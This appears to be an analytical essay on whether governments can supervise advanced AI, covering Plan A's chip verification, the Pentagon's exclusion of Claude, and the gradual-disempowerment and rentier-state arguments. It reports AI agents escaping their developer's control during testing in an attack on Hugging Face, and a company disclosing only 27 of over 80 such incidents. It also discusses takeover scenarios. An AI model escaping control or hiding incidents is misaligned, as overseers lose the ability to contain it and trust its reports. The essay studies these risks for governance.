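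If this is right, a slow government is a reasonable assumption in misuse scenarios, at least in America. But Sitaraman compares today's state with a high point, and lists fifteen forces that weaken it without weighing them against any that strengthen it. In 2020 the same government helped companies take vaccines against a new virus from design to emergency authorisation in under a year. It had money and a clear goal, so this is better evidence of what the state can do in a crisis than of how well it handles everyday supervision.

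### A government is not one mind

In stories about AI, "the United States" often fears something or "China" decides something. The political scientist Graham Allison objected to treating a government as one rational person in a 1969 article on the Cuban missile crisis and in *Essence of Decision* (1971), because it leads analysts to look for a purpose behind everything the government does. He argued that a government's actions can also be explained by large organisations following their routines, or by officials with different jobs and interests bargaining with one another, which may produce a result none of them wanted.

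The Soviet missile sites in Cuba show why it can be a mistake to treat a government as a single mind. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but the crews then laid out the sites much as they did at home, with little camouflage, and American analysts recognised the pattern in aerial photographs. Someone who assumed that one mind had planned both the shipping and the layout might have concluded that Moscow wanted the Americans to find the missiles.

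*AI 2027* partly meets Allison's objection because its oversight committee is divided, but it is less careful elsewhere. For example, it has AI rise from fifth to second on "the administration's priority list" in February 2027. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a researcher writing in a personal capacity finds this plausible for the Defense Department but not for President Trump. The leader in the story defers to his advisers, and the researcher considers Trump too unpredictable to fit that role. The researcher also doubts that China would suddenly "wake up" to AI, since societies usually change their minds gradually.

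Allison's objection makes scenarios less predictable without making them safer. A divided government might fail to agree on a reckless race or on stopping one. The objection also weakens any argument that moves directly from a country's interests to its actions, including the reassuring argument that no government would let itself lose control because that would be against its interests.

### The narrow corridor

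Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that people are free only in a "corridor" where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Borrowing Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign, they call the state a "despotic Leviathan" where society is too weak and an "absent Leviathan" where the state is too weak. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) places the United States and Britain inside the corridor, China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 on the despotic side, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo on the absent side. These results match the book, but they are weak confirmation because the language models had probably learned about the book in training.

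Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI as capable as skilled humans could push a free society towards either despotism or a state too weak to govern.

An overpowering state could use AI to watch camera feeds continuously and enforce every law to the letter. Many laws were written on the assumption that nobody would enforce them this strictly. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla recall self-driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. A police officer can overlook one driver, but software makes every rolling stop visible to the regulator. Inside the government, one centralised system could replace thousands of officials who each used their own judgement. For this to happen, the government must obtain capable AI and connect it to its records, surveillance must remain easier than evading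 it, and a few people must control the system unchecked.

A state could become ineffective if AI spread faster outside government than inside it. Companies and criminals could use AI to build financial structures and false identities that officials can't untangle, while billions of AI agents generated more activity than any agency could follow. Citizens might also stop respecting a government that worked much worse than private organisations run with AI. This outcome depends on powerful systems being widely available and on agencies adopting them slowly. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently, because it had no procedure for acting on the warnings. This was a single trial of an older kind of AI, but it shows that a government may be unable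 to act on the information AI gives it.

The paper gives no probabilities, and its two outcomes are less opposed than the image of a corridor suggests. A government could use AI to track its citizens everywhere and still not understand what AI companies were doing. A remedy for one problem can also worsen the other. If officials must approve everyone who runs a powerful model, fewer people can misuse one, but the officials gain a new means of control. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology, human oversight and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions, all of which require a government competent enough to introduce them and willing to accept limits on its power.

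### What Plan A asks of two governments

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a detailed proposal for US–China cooperation. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the plan's scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the scenario has America make only good decisions while every other country behaves realistically, even trying to cheat when that would benefit them.

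Even a wise president needs people and institutions to carry out a plan, so Plan A is a useful test of how much state capacity a safe outcome would require. Both governments would have to:

- order chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and factories such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, to supply only licensed customers, and let inspectors check
- find nearly all the AI chips already in use, from customer records and from the electricity that large data centres consume
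- move those chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors can inspect them
- install monitoring equipment that would take another year or two to develop
- raise the permitted level of AI capability together, at the same pace
- keep all this going for ten years or more

The first task is easier than it sounds, because few companies can make advanced chips and most are in the two countries or in places that depend on those countries. The methods for the other tasks are at least partly familiar. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten. Some need only a country's own intelligence gathering, some need access for inspectors, and some need agreements about hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also finds workable approaches, but Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed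 checks on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. Plan A avoids much of that problem at first by concentrating on data centres.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a useful comparison, because it also covered production, existing equipment and daily use.

| Task | Plan A | Iran nuclear deal |
|---|---|---|
| Control new production | Inspectors at chip factories check where each chip goes | International inspectors monitor production of key centrifuge parts for 20 years |
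| Deal with existing equipment | Find an estimated 98.5% of AI chips and move them to licensed sites | Iran takes about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service and stores them under monitoring |
| Check daily use | The rival country's auditors and devices monitor each data centre | Inspectors and cameras cover declared sites, with a procedure for demanding access to others |
| Countries under inspection | Both | Iran |

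Governments have lost the will to continue nuclear inspections while they still had the technical ability to carry them out, both in Iran and under the American-Russian treaties. The inspections in Iran worked fairly well. The International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but the United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, little more than two years after it took effect. The American-Russian nuclear treaties lasted much longer. The last of them, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

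Plan A is also far more ambitious than the Iran nuclear deal. Iran had two main enrichment plants, both owned by the state. AI chips belong to many private companies, which use them to serve customers and would probably resist rival auditors. The United States would also hold at least two presidential elections before 2040, and each winner would have to uphold Plan A.

A country with ten million advanced chips could still hide the remaining 1.5 per cent, or 150,000 chips, not far short of the 200,000 processors in the story of Sable. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a secret programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate could be sensitive to progress in software. Bullock and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models has halved about every eight months since 2012. At that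 pace, after roughly four years the hidden chips could do what the country's whole stock could do at the start. A secret programme would probably progress more slowly because it would have fewer chips for experiments, but it could borrow methods discovered elsewhere.

Alexander acknowledges that inspections will stop working once small computers can train dangerous AI, and that halting this trend might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Plan A could therefore begin inside the corridor but need steadily more intrusive government to keep working, which is why it is meant to finish within a decade or two.

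A reader commenting on *AI 2040* thinks its politics are the weakest part. Plan A assumes that by 2028 American leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and China. The reader adds that a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take over the companies instead of leaving it in private hands, and cites Prohibition as proof that American politics can be drastic. Prohibition is weak evidence of state capacity, though, because Congress provided only about 1,500 federal agents to enforce the ban on alcohol in a country of more than 100 million people. Chips should be easier to control than alcohol because people can't make them at home, but taking over a company would not by itself give officials the ability to run it safely.

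### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Two American cases from 2026 show what governments can already do to AI companies. In the first, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) excluded Anthropic's Claude models from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to relax contract terms that forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

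The department relied on a 2018 law that lets the head of an agency ban a supplier to reduce "supply chain risk", the risk that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt its use. The agency head must decide in writing that the ban is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In an emergency, the agency can act first and notify the company later. The majority pointed out that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed. The judges rejected the claim that the department was punishing Anthropic for its views on regulation, holding that the department had acted because the company refused a contract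 term.

Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company also says the ruling conflicts with a federal court's decision in California on a parallel designation. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

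The case is good evidence that governments are not helpless before AI companies. It also bears on coups, because a developer's restrictions could hinder a leader who wanted AI for mass surveillance, and a government that can penalise developers for such restrictions can weaken that obstacle. The department's defenders can reply that a private company shouldn't have a veto over an elected government's military operations. The exclusion was also not purely despotic in Mann's terms, since Congress passed the law and judges reviewed its use.

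But the department used its power as a customer. It could stop buying Claude and stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for it. The department had complained that it was uncertain how Claude would behave, and the ruling gave it no new way to find out.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. No court has yet ruled on the suit, which accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger a community. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes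 after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

That autumn, California sued one company for having too few safeguards while the federal government was defending its penalty on another for refusing to remove some. This fits Allison's view that a government is made up of actors with competing aims. A scenario that gives "the American government" one policy on AI would be hard to reconcile with these events.

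California's suit against OpenAI shows that a state can act under general laws, without waiting for AI-specific legislation. A state can also obtain information that a company has not made public. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

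The size of the penalty is uncertain because it depends on how a court counts violations. The law allows up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalty would be at most $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. If it counted a million Californians as separately misled, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and, more importantly, court orders that would change how the company works.

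The timing is less encouraging, since the attack lasted about two and a half days and California sued almost four months later. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would have known nothing while the agents were at work. Boone quotes the attorney general as writing that the full extent of the violations is still unknown.

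### Punishing a company and supervising a technology

To punish a company, a government needs a legal power, an identifiable target and evidence of something that has already happened. To supervise a technology, it needs to know what companies are doing now, employ people who can recognise danger, and be able to intervene in time. The events of 2026 show that American governments have a good deal of ability to punish companies but much less ability to supervise a technology.

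Punishment can partly substitute for supervision, since a company that expects a large enough penalty has a reason to supervise itself. Suppose leaving out a safeguard saves a company 100 million dollars, and the company has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. The penalty must exceed a billion dollars for the omission to lose money on average. Penalties work for harms that a company can pay for and a court can examine afterwards, but they work badly for a pandemic or an AI takeover, because the damage would exceed everything the company owned and there might be no court left to hear the case. Governments would have to punish companies for taking the risk, before any disaster, so someone would have to detect the risk first.

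This gap affects the scenarios differently. Mass-casualty misuse scenarios assume weak supervision, which the evidence so far mostly supports. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee has all the legal authority it needs over OpenBrain but can't tell how dangerous Agent-4 is, which resembles the situation in 2026 quite closely. A coup can succeed with much less supervision, because a government that can threaten companies and choose which AI its army uses may not need to understand the models in detail. But it does need them to obey, and plotters who couldn't check this would be taking a considerable risk.

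Governments could learn to supervise AI. The US government already stations inspectors permanently at nuclear power plants, and only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a few hundred skilled people might be enough to supervise them. Officials could set rules in advance for isolating dangerous tests, so they would not have to react within two and a half days. Public pressure could persuade governments to act and to fund the work. AI could do some of the inspectors' work, although METR's investigators had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack they were investigating.

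Sitaraman's evidence suggests building such an agency would take years. If AI improves as fast as it does in *AI 2027*, a government that started building one after the first disaster would probably be too late. But if AI improves over decades, the weak-state premise is much harder to defend.

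## Dependence: whether institutions serve people because they need their labour

A government that can supervise AI companies still needs a reason to do it for the public's benefit. Many writers on AI assume that governments serve people because they need their work, a need that AI could remove. Gradual disempowerment requires that institutions can manage without the work of nearly everyone, while plotters in a coup need only be able to replace soldiers and officials.

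### Two versions of the argument

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
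4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. A rich company can buy political influence and use it to get richer.
6. If several systems go wrong together, people could lose the power to command resources, and eventually even to feed themselves.

People's implicit influence over institutions is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Tax offices rely on most people paying without being forced, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this influence matters more than elections. They reason similarly about culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

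In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect firms to stop hiring junior staff once AI can do entry-level work, then to lay off the layers above, until a few boards decide that even the chief executive slows things down. Governments would by then depend on taxes from AI companies and would gain little by paying for schools. The title adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor citizens and bad governments. The analogy suggests judging how far the curse has advanced by how closely a government's reliance on corporate taxes approaches Saudi Arabia's reliance on oil. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

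Drago and Laine also draw on the history of weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate a battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and as mass infantry replaced chariots, power spread and economic inequality fell. They fear that AI will be more like bronze, concentrating power in a small elite.

Both arguments assume that powerful institutions treat ordinary people tolerably because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Drago and Laine expect a few owners and officials to stay in charge, while Kulveit and colleagues think that even those owners and officials could lose control.

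### Needing people and treating them well

Slave owners needed labour badly, so need alone can't explain good treatment. People gain from being needed only if they can leave, strike or refuse to pay. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century and made the survivors' work more valuable. In England wages rose and serfdom slowly disappeared, although Parliament tried to hold wages down by law. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later bound peasants to the land more tightly. Scarce labour can have either effect because, as the economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970, it gives workers more bargaining power but also gives landowners a stronger motive to take away their freedom.

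In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one defender of the paper argues that because even terrible governments needed their citizens, they have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of them. The Khmer Rouge was an exception, since it depended on Cambodians to grow rice but still caused the deaths of about a fifth of them or more in under four years.

The premise also has exceptions in the other direction. Rich democracies spend more on retired people, whose work they no longer need, than on almost any other group. Pensioners vote, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that this happens in societies where most adults still work, so it is weak evidence about a society where hardly anyone does. The nearest thing to such a society is a state that gets most of its revenue from oil.

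### What oil did to governments

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens' work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Exports of other minerals showed a similar pattern, but other commodities did not. Ross tested three explanations. A government with oil can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of it. It can also afford stronger security forces. And a country can get rich on oil without the education and new kinds of work that usually lead people to want a say in government.

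However, countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource wealth grew. Nineteen seemed to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that resource wealth does not make countries less democratic and may even make them more so.

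In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, so a century of the data could reveal nothing about oil's effects. And until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to give them better terms. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

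The politics changed soon afterwards. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often if we count only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers. Haber and Menaldo missed this partly because they didn't compare oil states with other countries. Oil states became a little more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world democratized much more.

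This is a good reply, though Andersen and Ross admit that they can't prove nationalisation was the cause. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale by one point over five years if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they use 1984. The effect also has regional exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without.

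Andersen and Ross note that in other studies oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies. Kulveit and colleagues also worry about AI's effect on democracies, and the oil record gives that worry much less support. Drago and Laine recognise this when they contrast the Democratic Republic of the Congo, poor despite its minerals, with Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and has since saved more than $300,000 per citizen. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that the two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. The objection is fair, but the broader studies also suggest that oil wealth does not generally undermine democracies.

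Who collects the profits also matters. Oil did little visible harm to democracy while private companies kept the profits, and private companies, mostly American, collect most of the profits from AI today. If the oil precedent holds, the danger grows when a government takes those profits. A country with no AI industry could instead lose its income tax revenue and have nothing to replace it.

The comparison with oil states may still understate the danger, because an oil-rich ruler needs people to run the ministries and put down protests, and AI might do both jobs.

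### Poverty in Saudi Arabia and Oman

Some writers on AI overstate the harm rentier states do to their people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose taxing AI services by the number of tokens (small chunks of text) a model processes. In arguing for the tax, they name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and write, without giving figures, that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty".

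The description is partly true of Venezuela, where the economy collapsed in the 2010s, but it is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income countries. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) uses Oman as an example of generosity and compares it with Equatorial Guinea, in a passage that Drago and Laine quote. The two countries had about the same resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and both were desperately poor in the early 1970s. By 2010, child mortality in Oman had fallen from 159 to 9 per thousand births, well below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

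Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolution. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar and used welfare to win people over. A wider statistical comparison of oil-rich and oil-poor states supports the idea that rulers spend more on welfare when a movement threatens to overthrow the whole system.

The Gulf states pose another problem for the labour premise. Foreigners hold most private-sector jobs in Saudi Arabia and Oman, and for decades the law tied a migrant's right to stay to a single employer. The people whose work the economy most needed therefore had the fewest rights, while citizens received the benefits. Citizens still have little say in national government, so their position resembles the milder version of gradual disempowerment, in which people live comfortably without power.

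Drago and Laine accept that threats of revolt produced welfare states in the Gulf, but they don't expect such threats to protect anyone from AI. A ruler who buys people off can return to repression, and with AI surveillance and cheap drones there may be no revolt to fear. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the premise, because institutions would now have to stop fearing people as well as needing their work. For that to happen, AI would have to do much more than office jobs.

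The token tax could itself weaken governments' incentive to look after their citizens. Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce the tax before they lose that incentive, but by the logic of the rentier state, a government funded by token taxes needs its citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this difficulty in any plan to redistribute AI profits, since people would depend on the state for money while the state would no longer depend on them for it.

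### Why rulers extended the vote

If rulers gave people the vote because they needed them, they might take it away when that need ends. Kulveit and colleagues base this argument on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that European rulers had to bargain with their subjects for taxes and soldiers, and gave up some power in return. Historians and economists have at least three other explanations for why rulers extended the vote, and British history has examples of each.

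Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. People would expect elites to break a promise of higher wages or cheaper bread once the danger passed, but the vote was more convincing because it was hard to take back. Lord Grey, who led the government behind the Reform Act of 1832, said he wanted to prevent a revolution. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that places close to the farm riots of 1830–31 were more likely to elect reformers.

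Rivalry within the elite also mattered. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives, wanting to outmanoeuvre the Liberals, passed a bill that went further than the Liberals' failed one and roughly doubled the electorate. War was important in 1918, when Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, partly because soldiers abroad would otherwise have failed the residence test. It also gave the vote to many women over 30, but not to most of the young women who had worked in the munitions factories, so it was hardly rewarding the workers it had needed most.

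| Explanation | What gave people influence | British example | Could AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Rulers needed taxes and work | Kings had to ask Parliament for money | Yes, if AI produces most of the income |
| Fear of revolt | People could riot or rebel | 1832 | Yes, if AI can police a whole country |
| Rivalry among elites | Parties wanted new supporters | 1867 | Not directly, while elections still decide who governs |
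| War | Rulers needed soldiers | 1918 | Yes, if machines do the fighting |

These explanations overlap. A crowd tore down the railings of Hyde Park the year before Disraeli's reform, and an army's need for soldiers is a kind of dependence. Adam Przeworski compared extensions of the vote around the world and concluded in 2009 that poorer men mostly won it through the threat of revolution, while women mostly gained it when parties expected to benefit. On that evidence, the need for labour was at most one cause among several. AI could still remove most of the other causes, so this history weakens the premise about labour more than it weakens the conclusion.

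Keeping the vote may not depend on labour either. Louisiana's economy relied heavily on black workers when the state adopted literacy and property tests aimed at black voters in its 1898 constitution. The number of black men registered to vote fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. White politicians could do this because they controlled the state government and the federal government didn't stop them.

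### Why states built schools

Kulveit and colleagues say that a state's need for an educated workforce and a motivated army gave it a reason to invest in public education. They cite *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, for the broader point that public schooling was a response to the state's dependence on its citizens. But Paglayan argues that states built schools to teach obedience. She found that primary schooling in Europe and Latin America tended to expand after civil wars, when elites feared the masses. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded schooling in the rebel provinces to teach respect for authority rather than as a concession.

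The citation therefore supports Kulveit and colleagues only loosely. The governments Paglayan describes needed submission from their citizens rather than labour, and they didn't build schools to serve people's interests. The dates also count against the idea that industry's need for workers came before compulsory schooling. Prussia ordered children to attend school in 1763, when it was still overwhelmingly agricultural, while England, the first industrial country, made attendance compulsory only in 1880.

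Employers' needs did matter later. Oded Galor and Omer Moav found that British members of Parliament were more likely to back the Education Act of 1902, which expanded secondary schooling, if industries in their constituencies needed skilled workers. Demand for skills may better explain why states extended schooling beyond basic literacy, even if fear of rebellion better explains why they first taught everyone to read.

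The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If schools exist to produce workers, a government with capable AI might let them decay. If schools exist to produce obedience, the government might keep them open as long as it worried about rebellion, and use AI tutors to teach loyalty to each child individually. Paglayan's history gives no reassurance that schools will go on serving children.

### If people own the machines

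Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI took nearly all the jobs, the money it earned would still go to people. Human wages would disappear, but people would own the companies, chips and land, and AI could invest the proceeds for them. Even if AI systems earned wages of their own, owners could keep building chips and running more copies until competition drove those wages down to the cost of the computing power. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

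Davidson accepts that this would concentrate wealth and power enormously. But he thinks that power held by a few people is different from the disempowerment of everyone, and he doubts that those few would lose control. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

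For most people the distinction might be small. The poorer half of Americans receive roughly 13 per cent of the country's income before tax but own only about 2.5 per cent of household wealth. If all income went to owners in proportion to their wealth, the economy would have to grow about fivefold before the poorer half received as much as they do now. At 10 per cent growth a year, that would take 17 years. They might then be comfortable, but their share of the economy would have fallen by four-fifths and they would have lost the power to strike.

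Beren Millidge, in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (2025), doubts that even the owners of capital would be safe. His main example, as Kulveit and colleagues summarise it, is the English landed aristocracy, which was very powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example only partly supports him, because the historian William Rubinstein found that landowners still made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880, a century after industrialisation began. Aristocrats with coal under their fields or land in London often did very well. Owners can survive a change in technology if it is slow enough, or if they hold some of the right assets.

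Buying the right assets can be difficult. A commenter replying to Davidson pointed out in 2025 that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic's shares were trading by November 2026, but ordinary investors had missed years of growth. Another commenter answered that investment rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they don't explain how AI would overtake its owners. Davidson concluded that the rules favour people who are allowed to invest, which again concentrates wealth among some humans.

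### What protects the owners

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that property and taxes both depend on the state. A share certificate is worth something only while courts and police enforce it. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, when the state already protects everyone's property. A good answer, given on Kulveit's behalf, was that someone who loses their savings can still work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. In a world without wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

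Davidson suggests that governments could use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, require them to keep it invested and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without needing new payments from the state every year. This would help if a government neglected its citizens or ran short of money, but much less if it wanted to take the capital back, since it would also write and enforce the rules.

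Kulveit also doubts that the people formally in charge would keep real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King no longer decides how to spend it. A commenter objected that British kings lost power by force rather than gradually, since Parliament's side beheaded Charles I and drove out James II. That is true of the decisive changes, but the monarch's power to refuse assent to bills fell out of use. No monarch has used it since 1708, and no law has ever abolished it.

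Kulveit asks whom a modern government's AI would obey. If it served the state as an institution, officials might end up approving decisions they no longer made. If it served the president personally, the country would have moved from a republic towards a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would neglect the state's formal duty to protect its people. Kulveit would have to answer that institutions often pursue aims other than their official ones. That is plausible, but people usually notice, and they can still change the institution if its AI lets them.

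Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes without gross errors. Davidson often has in mind AI that also tells its users the truth and looks after their interests. He finds one version of gradual disempowerment coherent, in which AI systems seek no power but don't fully serve people either. He doubts this halfway state would last, because companies could have millions of AI researchers work on improving alignment during the years disempowerment would take.

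One of Kulveit's co-authors is less hopeful, and expects the safest systems to perform much worse than the alternatives. In that case, people could know how to build aligned AI and still use something else because their competitors did. Davidson's ten-to-one guess applies to a world that has solved alignment, so it would be of little use for predicting what happens if people have the solution but don't use it because it performs too poorly to compete.

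## Attack and defence in misuse scenarios

Misuse scenarios such as Nielsen's story of the doomsday cultist don't need a misaligned machine, but they do need four other claims:

- Somebody wants to cause mass death.
- Lack of knowledge is the main thing holding them back.
- AI will supply the knowledge.
- Defences won't improve as fast as attacks.

### Who wants mass death

Brian Jenkins, an analyst at RAND, told a committee of the California State Assembly in *Will terrorists go nuclear?* (1975) that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". The well-known groups of the day, such as the IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in Spain, had political aims and had not killed in large numbers. Jenkins added in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976) that mass casualties could alienate the population, so he thought hoaxes and minor nuclear incidents more likely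 than a bomb.

Jenkins's argument works for groups that need public support. *Catastrophe Update* recounts how Bruce Hoffman, whom Jenkins had mentored at RAND, challenged it almost twenty years later, arguing that people who kill as a religious duty may have no human audience to please. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, and al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 on 11 September 2001. In RAND's *Nuclear Terror* (2007), Jenkins wrote that al-Qaeda certainly had nuclear ambitions, though probably not the means.

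Even so, a group that wants to kill thousands of people may not want a pandemic. Al-Qaeda, for example, hoped to win over Muslims around the world, and a contagious virus would have killed them too. The scenario best fits apocalyptic cults and individuals who want to die and take others with them. In 2015, for instance, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his airliner, killing himself and the 149 other people on board.

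People who would start a pandemic if they could are rare, but that is reassuring only while the necessary skills are rare too. Suppose there are 1,000 such people in the world, and one person in 100,000 has the skills. If intent and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01. If AI raised the share of people with the skills to one in 100, the expected number would rise to 10, even if the number with the intent stayed the same.

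A person can also have both intent and skill without any help from AI. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) describes cases in which the users were also scientists. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, reports that one of them wanted help with a grant application for research that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). An AI company sees what its users ask for, and in biology harmful and well-meant requests often look the same.

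### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The usual objection to the claim about knowledge is that the most important kind is tacit, which people learn by practice and can't easily put into words. If so, an attacker could have every relevant document and still fail, and AI would not help much because it mainly supplies text.

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley developed this argument before language models existed. Vogel interviewed scientists who had made a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and found that they had relied on craft skills that their published method did not convey. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ouagrham-Gormley examined Soviet, American and other weapons programmes. To start producing anthrax at a new plant in Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union had to bring in experienced staff from elsewhere because written instructions were not enough. She also argues that the way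 a programme is organised matters, because secrecy keeps colleagues from learning from one another. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin apparently killed nobody.

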